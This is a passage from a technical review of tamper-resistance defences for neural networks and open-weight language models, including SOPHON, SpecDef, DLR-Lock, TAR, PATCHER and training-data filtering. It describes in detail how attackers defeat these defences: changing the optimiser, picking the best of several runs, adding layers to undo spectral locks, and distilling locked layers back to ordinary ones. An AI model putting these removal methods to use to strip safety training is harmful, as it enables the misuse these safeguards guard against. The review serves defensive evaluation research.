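NTL gave no protection here. A new head worked better on the NTL model's frozen features than on the unprotected model's, perhaps because the owner had trained the NTL model on CIFAR-10 images to make it fail on them. Head-only training had failed against NTL in Hong and colleagues' benchmark, so whether this attack works seems to depend on the model and the datasets.

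SOPHON looks very strong in this table, but the attacker used gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.0001. Deng and colleagues also tried other training algorithms and ran three of them for another 30 passes.

| Training algorithm | New model, 20 passes | SOPHON, 10 passes | SOPHON, 20 passes | SOPHON, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 10.2% | 10.6% | – |
| Nesterov | 62.6% | 10.1% | 10.4% | – |
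| Adagrad | 64.2% | 9.9% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 17.6% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 10.0% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

With Adam, the attacker made no progress for ten passes, or about 2,500 steps, and then accuracy rose quickly. The defence held for much longer than the 50 steps its training had simulated. Deng and colleagues reported that the attacker finally scored 10 to 13 points higher than training from scratch, but needed about ten times as many passes. They had defined any result better than training from scratch as a partial success for the attacker. Full fine-tuning also defeated SOPHON in Hong and colleagues' benchmark.

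The learning-rate tests also suggest that the protected model still had the information it needed. At a rate of 0.00001, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 1%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A model can be wrong that consistently only if its outputs depend on the correct class. At a rate of 0.01, accuracy averaged 39% with a standard deviation of 35 points, so some runs overcame the protection and others did not. An attacker could repeat the run and keep the best model.

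The other tests covered four more forbidden datasets and four more network designs, and accuracy after 20 passes never exceeded 20%. Another test used an image generator trained on CIFAR-100 and designed to resist learning faces. After 20 passes over face images, its error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch. The error was still falling, so this test may also have ended too early.

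### Pruning as a defence

A model's owner can also use pruning to protect it. In *Non-transferable Pruning*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a heavily pruned network might keep only what the source task needs, leaving little for an attacker to reuse. In a preliminary test, they removed the smallest weights from a ResNet-18 trained on USPS digits. Heavy pruning made the model less useful for other datasets, but it also badly reduced accuracy on USPS. Light pruning sometimes made the model easier to adapt.

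Their full method chooses the weights more carefully. It minimises the error on the source domain, subtracts a capped target error as NTL does, and adds a third term:

γ × (distance of class averages from their common centre) / (spread of features within each class)

This term uses only features from target images, and γ sets its strength. Training pulls the class averages together and spreads out the images within each class, so the classes overlap. Like the distance term in NTL, this term is meant to extend the protection beyond the head.

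The method combines this training with pruning by keeping two versions of the weights. It trains the first to minimise the loss above while staying close to the second. The second is a copy of the first with every value shrunk towards zero and the smallest set to exactly zero. The method alternates between updating the two, with a correction for their remaining difference, until the network is sparse enough.

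Ding and colleagues also proposed a better way to measure resistance. They fine-tune the protected model on target datasets of many sizes, train new models from scratch on the same datasets, and plot both sets of accuracies against the logarithm of the dataset size. The score is the area between the two curves, positive if the stolen weights help the attacker overall and negative if they hinder. The score averaged −0.54 across their pairs of source and target domains, so the attacker would usually have done better to start from scratch.

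This measure avoids a weakness of testing at a single dataset size, where a model can look well protected only because the attacker had too little data. But an average can hide dataset sizes at which the stolen weights still help the attacker. Once the score is below zero, lowering it further gives the owner little extra protection, because a sensible attacker discards the weights.

### What counts as a lock

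SOPHON and non-transferable pruning both require the owner to name the forbidden task and supply examples of it. A model lock is meant to make adaptation to any task more expensive, including harmless ones. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, define a lock by two conditions. The locked model must perform almost as well as the original, and for every new task and every target level of performance,

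cost of adapting the locked model ≥ κ × cost of adapting the original

where κ is greater than 1. The cost is that of the cheapest attack that reaches the target, in hours of computing on graphics processors, and it includes any failed trials needed to find good settings. The attacker has the weights and knows how the lock works. The attacker's budget is far smaller than the cost of pretraining an equivalent model, or of training one to imitate the locked model's outputs. No lock could stop someone who can afford either.

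### Locking by spectral deformation

In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues described an earlier lock meant to make training unstable. They aimed to slow convergence so much that no downstream task would be practical to learn. Zheng and colleagues had used the curvature of the error to slow training only on a chosen harmful task.

Suppose, for example, that a layer multiplies its input by 2. The owner replaces it with two layers, the first multiplying by 20,000 and the second by 0.0001. The output is the same, but it is now so sensitive to the second weight that raising that weight by 0.0001 doubles it. For an input of 1 and a loss of half the squared error, the curvature for that weight is 20,000², or 400 million. Gradient descent on it is stable only at learning rates below 2/400,000,000, or 0.000000005. The limit for the original single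 weight was 2.

In a real network, the weights of a layer form a matrix that stretches its input by different amounts, called singular values, in different directions. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved that the curvature has a lower bound, which rises with the largest singular value of a weight matrix. Their algorithm, SpecDef, multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each of a few layers by a factor α and inserts another layer that cancels the change. Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about 0.000001, so an attacker has no workable rate left if the curvature makes every higher rate unstable.

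They tested SpecDef on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, after making it unlearn hazardous biology. Without the lock, fine-tuning restored the knowledge within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α set to 10,000 in five layers, the model broke down in every run at all five learning rates tested. The lock itself changed general benchmark scores by at most about one point.

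A weak lock can help the attacker, because larger gradients speed up training until they make it unstable. On a model with 20 billion weights, harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate took 580 steps without the lock and 16 steps with α at 1,000. At least one of these runs damaged the model's general language ability. Training failed when α was 10,000.

### What the limits result proves

In the example, the owner's two layers multiply to 2, so an attacker can merge them and remove the lock. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and prove a more general limit.

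The first part of the proof shows that an owner who wants to raise the curvature without limit while preserving the model's outputs has to change the weight matrices. This result applies to feed-forward networks with data of bounded size and activation functions that do not greatly amplify their inputs, with similar limits on the functions' first two derivatives.

The second part shows how to reverse such a change. Suppose the largest singular value in any of n layers is M. By adding at most (k − 1) × n linear layers, the attacker can reduce it to

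M^(1/k)

If M is 1,000,000 and k is 3, the attacker replaces one layer that stretches its input a millionfold with three that each stretch it by 100. The model gives the same outputs, but training no longer involves a single huge factor. The owner can raise M tenfold with almost no effort, but the number of extra layers the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of M.

Experiments on one locked layer of Llama-3.1-8B matched this prediction. The attacker needed one extra layer when α was 100,000, two when it was 1 million and three when it was 1 billion. In every case, training failed when the largest remaining factor was about 1,000 or more and worked when it was about 320 or less.

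Locking every layer increased the memory and time the attack needed. On a model with 360 million weights, the attack made the locked network about four times larger for an α of 100,000 and ten times larger for 10 million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which a determined attacker could easily manage.

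The theorem gives an amount of resources that is enough to undo the lock, but other attacks may need less, as merging the layers shows for SpecDef. It covers only protections that work by raising curvature, not those that destroy information about the forbidden task or increase the resources needed for each training step. Rosati and colleagues conclude that their lock can help prevent accidental removal of safeguards but cannot provide security against a capable attacker.

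### Locking with deep, thin layers

Sakamoto and colleagues tried to raise the cost of each training step. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, and each block contains an ordinary network with one wide hidden layer, called an MLP. Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces every MLP with a long chain of thin layers that computes nearly the same function. Each layer updates its input h as follows:

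new h = h + a × U σ(V × normalised h)

V reduces h to a few numbers, σ is a simple non-linear function, U expands the result back to full width, and a is a learned scale. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, h has 1,024 entries and V reduces them to 32. Each layer then has 2 × 1,024 × 32 weights plus 1,024 for the normalisation, a total of 66,560. The original MLP had about 9.4 million weights, enough for 141 of these layers.

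The chain is meant to make training the model much harder than running it. A program that only runs the model can discard each layer's result once the next layer has used it. Training needs those results to compute gradients, so a chain of 141 layers requires much more memory to train. The owner first trains each chain separately to copy its MLP, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's predictions.

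The memory requirement alone is a weak barrier, because an attacker can store only some of the results and recompute the rest. This standard technique raises computation by about a third. In the experiments, the larger effect was that locked models learned less from each token, the unit of text a language model processes. The table compares the resources needed to reach the best loss the locked model achieved. The last three rows use a model that Sakamoto and colleagues pretrained themselves.

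| Model | New training data | Tokens needed, locked ÷ original | Running time, locked ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Wikipedia text | 4.8 | 109 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Wikipedia text | 10.0 | 189 |
| Own 8B model | Wikipedia text | 2.4 | 40 |
| Own 8B model | Mathematics | 1.6 | 28 |
| Own 8B model | Computer code | 1.6 | 27 |

The running times overstate the protection because they come from unoptimised software. For a single chain, standard compilation cut the extra training time by 60–91%. A safer estimate for Qwen3-0.6B is a 6.4-fold increase in computation, because training needs 4.8 times as many tokens and a third more computation per token. On sentiment classification, which may require little change to the MLPs, the locked 8B model reached 90% accuracy in slightly fewer steps than the original, so the lock slowed the attacker only by making each step take longer.

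Sakamoto and colleagues also fine-tuned models on unsafe answers. Models with the lock took 17 to 39 times longer to reach their own best loss than models without it. The researchers measured how well the models predicted unsafe answers, which does not directly show how harmful the models' own answers became.

The lock also makes the model perform worse for its owner. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.0% to 58.1%. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute this to too little training of the chains and to a mismatch between their data and Qwen's original training data. Their own models lost less on most tests, but these models scored near chance on MMLU even before locking, so they provide no evidence on whether better-matched data would preserve knowledge.

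### One recovery can serve every later task

An attacker can reverse the process by training an ordinary MLP to copy each chain. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this takes about as much compute as applying the lock, and they consider it the most important attack. After one recovery, the attacker can adapt the model to any number of tasks, each with the same compute as before the lock, or publish it so that others don't have to repeat the recovery.

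If recovery takes 100 times as much work as an ordinary adaptation, and the lock makes each adaptation take 6.4 times as much, recovering the model first takes less total work once attackers need at least nineteen adaptations. Nineteen adaptations of the locked model take 19 × 6.4 = 121.6 units, while recovery followed by nineteen ordinary adaptations takes 100 + 19 = 119. A group of attackers who share the unlocked model would reach nineteen adaptations quickly.

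Recovery may not take much computation. Locking Qwen3-0.6B took about 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, pretraining a model of that size on 140 billion tokens, as Sakamoto and colleagues did, takes about 5 × 10^20. Recovery would then take little more than 1% as much computation as pretraining. They point out that recovery works best with data similar to the owner's, which an attacker may lack. But κ compares single adaptations, so even a large value is of little use in judging a model that many people want to unlock.

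### AdaLoc and updates by the owner

Many use restrictions depend on a secret key, but when owners update such a model by fine-tuning it, the new weights may work without the key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaLoc, which is designed to prevent this.

AdaLoc selects a small set of weights that strongly affect the model's output, stores their positions and values as the key, and sets them to zero in the copy that customers receive. The owner confines all later training to these weights, so an update changes only the key. In tests on image and language models, authorised users got accuracy comparable to full fine-tuning. Without the key, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 1.02%, about the same as guessing. Older key-based schemes left unauthorised users with 76% to 93% accuracy after the same kind of update.

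The locked copy is 1.02% accurate before any attempt to repair it. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can also fine-tune the copy with a limited amount of suitable data, and they argue that reconstructing the missing weights could take a supercomputer millions of years. That estimate matters only if the attacker needs the exact original values, but any values that make the model accurate would do. The attacker may also be able to tell from the zeros which weights to train.

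The owner can adapt the whole model to new data by training only this small set of weights. An attacker would train the same weights, but starting from zeros instead of useful values. Fine-tuning without a key had already defeated SpanKey. A convincing test of AdaLoc would therefore give the attacker labelled data, train both the zeroed weights alone and the full network at several learning rates, and compare the results with a new model trained on the same data.

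## 2024 to 2026: safety protections in open-weight language models

The owner of a locked model wants to make every new use difficult, but developers who publish a language model's weights usually want people to adapt it, and only want to stop it from helping with a few dangerous tasks, such as building weapons. They can train the model to refuse such requests, or try to ensure that it lacks the knowledge to fulfil them.

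Replacing the head matters much less for language models than for image classifiers. A language model's head scores every token in its vocabulary, and the model writes by picking one token after another. Refusals and harmful answers use the same vocabulary, so an attacker doesn't need a head with new classes. The existing head can already produce the words of a harmful answer, while a random one would first need training to produce coherent text. The head is also the same for every request, so whether the model refuses depends on the features the head receives from earlier layers. Researchers therefore test these protections mainly with fine-tuning.

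A model that refuses a request may still contain the knowledge needed to answer it, so an attacker only has to remove the refusal. If the knowledge is really missing, the attacker has to supply it. Researchers usually test refusals by counting how many harmful requests the model fulfils. To test knowledge, they often use WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, on which random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself.

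### TAR trains against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea behind SOPHON, training against simulated fine-tuning, to language models with 8 billion weights. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), begins with an ordinary protection. For dangerous knowledge, this step pushes the model's features for dangerous text towards random vectors. The owner then repeats a second stage 750 times, in which simulated attackers fine-tune copies of the model for 64 steps and the owner adjusts the original weights θ to reduce

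λ × (average safety error after the attacks) + (error on ordinary text) + (change in the features of ordinary text)

The factor λ, set to 3 or 4, weights the safety error. The last two terms keep the model useful.

The choice of safety error mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's error, the model learned to raise that error sharply in the first few steps, but the error was low later in the attack. They had more success training the model to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens. The simulated attacker then failed throughout its 64 steps.

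They tested the result against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives average WMDP accuracy, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on general-knowledge questions for the unprotected model and for TAR before any attack. RMU is an older method that also scrambles the features of dangerous text, but without simulated attacks.

| Subject | Unprotected | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge |
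|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

RMU lost nearly all its effect, while the model protected with TAR still scored close to random guessing in two of the three subjects, even though the attacks ran for about eight times as many steps as the simulated ones. TAR lowers the model's general-knowledge score by about 11 points.

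TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks, the protected model fulfilled an average of 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the same model with only its original refusal training. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that some kinds of fine-tuning still broke the protection against dangerous knowledge.

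### Small changes in the test reverse the result

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, which pushes the features of harmful questions and answers towards noise. They used the models the inventors had released and at first changed almost nothing about the attacks.

The RepNoise tests had always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The original results fell within the range they observed, but at two of the three learning rates the worst run left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence. For TAR, they repeated three attacks that had originally failed or only partly succeeded. In every case, the most successful of five runs, which is the one an attacker would keep, raised accuracy on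 the biosecurity questions above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

Switching to a widely used training program or slightly changing the training schedule made the attacks more reliable. Even without any further training, the first released version of TAR scored above 45% on WMDP when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or another model read the answers, compared with about 25% in the standard format. The second version fixed this but responded poorly to harmless biology questions.

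Qi and colleagues traced much of TAR's resistance to the start of fine-tuning, when gradients were so large that the first steps damaged the model. Runs that avoided this instability recovered most of the lost accuracy. Locks that raise the curvature have a similar weakness.

TAR's inventors originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps and 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on the same fine-tuning attack. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Qi and colleagues recommend narrow claims like those made for safes, where a rating can mean that the safe withstood an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes.

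### TamperBench compares 21 models

In February 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one changes the model's internal values while it runs. The harm scores below come from StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1, and include only attacks that reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy by no more than 10%. Without that limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

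At least one attack on each model raised its harm score above 0.74. Among models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defence, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller trials with larger models gave 0.88 for one with 32 billion weights and 0.93 for one with 70 billion, so size did not protect them.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence. TAR did best, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Because the utility limit is relative, an attack on TAR only had to preserve the ability that remained after the defence was applied. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's general ability and reduced the harm caused by benign fine-tuning from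 0.35 to 0.26, but did not change the average score under malicious attacks.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. On the two models that already refused harmful requests, four of the defences left the average harm score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, but their harm scores still averaged at least 0.70. TAR lowered the harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

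The defences worked better against a deliberately weak attack. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for that attack, it reduced one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither of the two defences they tuned brought any score below 0.82. Differences in attack strength may explain much of the disagreement in the literature. A 2025 review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that inventors often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while in independent tests the best defences resisted several hundred.

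### PATCHER simulates longer attacks

A natural response is to simulate stronger attacks, but TAR runs new ones for every step of the owner's training, so longer attacks quickly become expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), published in June, introduces a method called PATCHER that reuses each attack many times:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps.
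2. Subtract the original weights θ from the copy's weights. The difference, δ, is the attack vector.
3. Train the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both at its own weights and with the attack vector added.
4. Repeat the whole cycle 15 times.

The third step minimises

½ × error on safe answers(θ + δ) + ½ × error on safe answers(θ)

The owner took 15,000 steps and the simulated attacker 4,500. Running a new 300-step attack for each of the owner's steps would have required 4.5 million attacker steps. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when the attacks ran in parallel on separate processors.

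The paper also gives a theoretical reason to simulate longer attacks. The owner's method only approximates the gradient that would best protect against a real attack. If the real attack takes T_test steps at learning rate η and the simulated one takes T_train, the relative error in that gradient is at most

η × [M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms

M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients for harmful and safe answers change, and G limits the ratio of the two gradients' sizes. The second term shrinks as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one. But if the real attack takes 2,000 steps, extending the simulated one from 50 to 300 steps reduces that term by only 13%. In the experiments, this extension greatly improved the defence, so the bound cannot explain most of the gain.

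In the main test, the attack on each model lasted 2,000 steps. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled after the attack, first for ordinary safety training and then for PATCHER, on three sets of test requests.

| Model | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.0%, 18.2% | 38.8%, 18.1% | 58.6%, 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2%, 33.1% | 39.7%, 20.4% | 67.2%, 31.0% |
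| Llama3-8B | 90.7%, 56.4% | 48.3%, 26.0% | 91.3%, 55.5% |

These are relative reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% for the smallest model, which could still learn mathematics from further training. Renewing the attack vector every 200 steps instead of every 1,000 lowered the AdvBench figure further, to 8.8%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training on the two smaller models.

The largest model still fulfilled more than half the requests in two of the three sets. Most of the attacker's examples in this test were harmless, so the test resembles training on a contaminated dataset more than a determined attempt to remove refusals. The defence also worked best when the attacker's harmful examples came from the same collection as the simulated attacker's. With examples from one other collection, the smallest model's AdvBench figure was 71.4%, little better than the 76.1% for ordinary safety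 training. Some changes to the attacker's training settings raised the overall rate above 60%.

The measured benefit also depends on which judge grades the answers. The percentages above come from one language model acting as judge. With that judge, the smallest model averaged 51% over the three sets with ordinary safety training and 21% with PATCHER. With four other judges, the averages were 14% to 22% for ordinary training and 10% to 17% for PATCHER, a relative reduction of only about a quarter. PATCHER ranked first with all five judges, so it probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

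### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

TAR and PATCHER modify a model that has already been trained on a very wide range of text. The alternative is to remove dangerous material before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which were fewer than 10% of all documents. In one version, a small classifier then determined which flagged documents to discard. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

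The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on questions about biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version of the test that never presented the choices side by side.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated encyclopaedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's features for harmful text.

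This is the strongest result for any of these protections, but the attacker's budget was small. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the model's training data. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think getting good data may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce. No one knows how much data an attacker would need to restore a truly dangerous ability.

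Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract before the question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A person who can find the right document may not need the model much, although it could still help them understand the document.

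O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose developers had filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of the training data. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest this is because technical knowledge consists of precise facts found in relatively few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or compliant. Filtering may therefore keep a model from learning technical knowledge but do little to make it refuse requests.

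A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. Their filter removes individual tokens, so it can delete a medical phrase and keep the rest of the document. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to training with about one 30th of the computation. These fractions measure how much the model failed to learn, not how hard it is to teach the model afterwards. When measured by the difficulty of teaching the model afterwards, token filtering was about ten times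 as robust as a leading unlearning method.

Pruning can also serve as a protection. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training. The developer deletes those weights before publishing the model and can keep the complete version for trusted users.

### Suppressed knowledge and knowledge never learned

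Qi and colleagues proposed a simple test for whether a model has lost some knowledge or only stopped showing it. If the knowledge is gone, training on data that does not contain it should not bring it back. RepNoise and TAR both failed. A small amount of harmless training restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions, and the TAR model recovered most of its score on the biosecurity questions after training on text chosen to exclude the forbidden material. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues passed when trained on encyclopaedia text. The evidence therefore supports a distinction between knowledge suppressed after training and knowledge the model never acquired.

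However, leaving something out of a network's training does not make it hard to learn later. New heads on image classifiers could often recognise classes that the network had never been trained on, and a language model trained on a lot of biology is similarly well prepared to learn more.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how quickly this happens, again with medicine as the stand-in. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of those documents to suppress medical knowledge during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that increased its error on medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. RMU was again applied after training, here to a model trained on filtered data.

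| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

RMU used as many medical tokens as suppression during training, but at the largest size the RMU model needed about one-fourteenth as much fine-tuning to catch up, so timing evidently matters a great deal. When Glarou and Jaggi started suppression later in training and kept the number of suppression steps the same, models became harder to fine-tune, so earlier suppression does not simply last longer. In the 521-million-weight model, starting early kept about 85% of the resistance to fine-tuning and did less damage to general knowledge and biology.

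The largest model was trained on about 20 billion tokens, so 2.09 million is only roughly 0.01% of that. On medical questions, its advantage over token filtering had also disappeared by the end of a longer attack equal to 0.08% of the original training.

The figure of 0.10 million tokens for document filtering is far below the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the two experiments differed in their models, their subjects and the attacker's goal. Predicting medical papers well depends partly on their style and vocabulary, which a model can probably pick up from a little text, whereas answering questions about specific facts requires the facts themselves. A developer who wants to know how much training would restore missing knowledge should therefore test the model on the task an attacker would need it to do.
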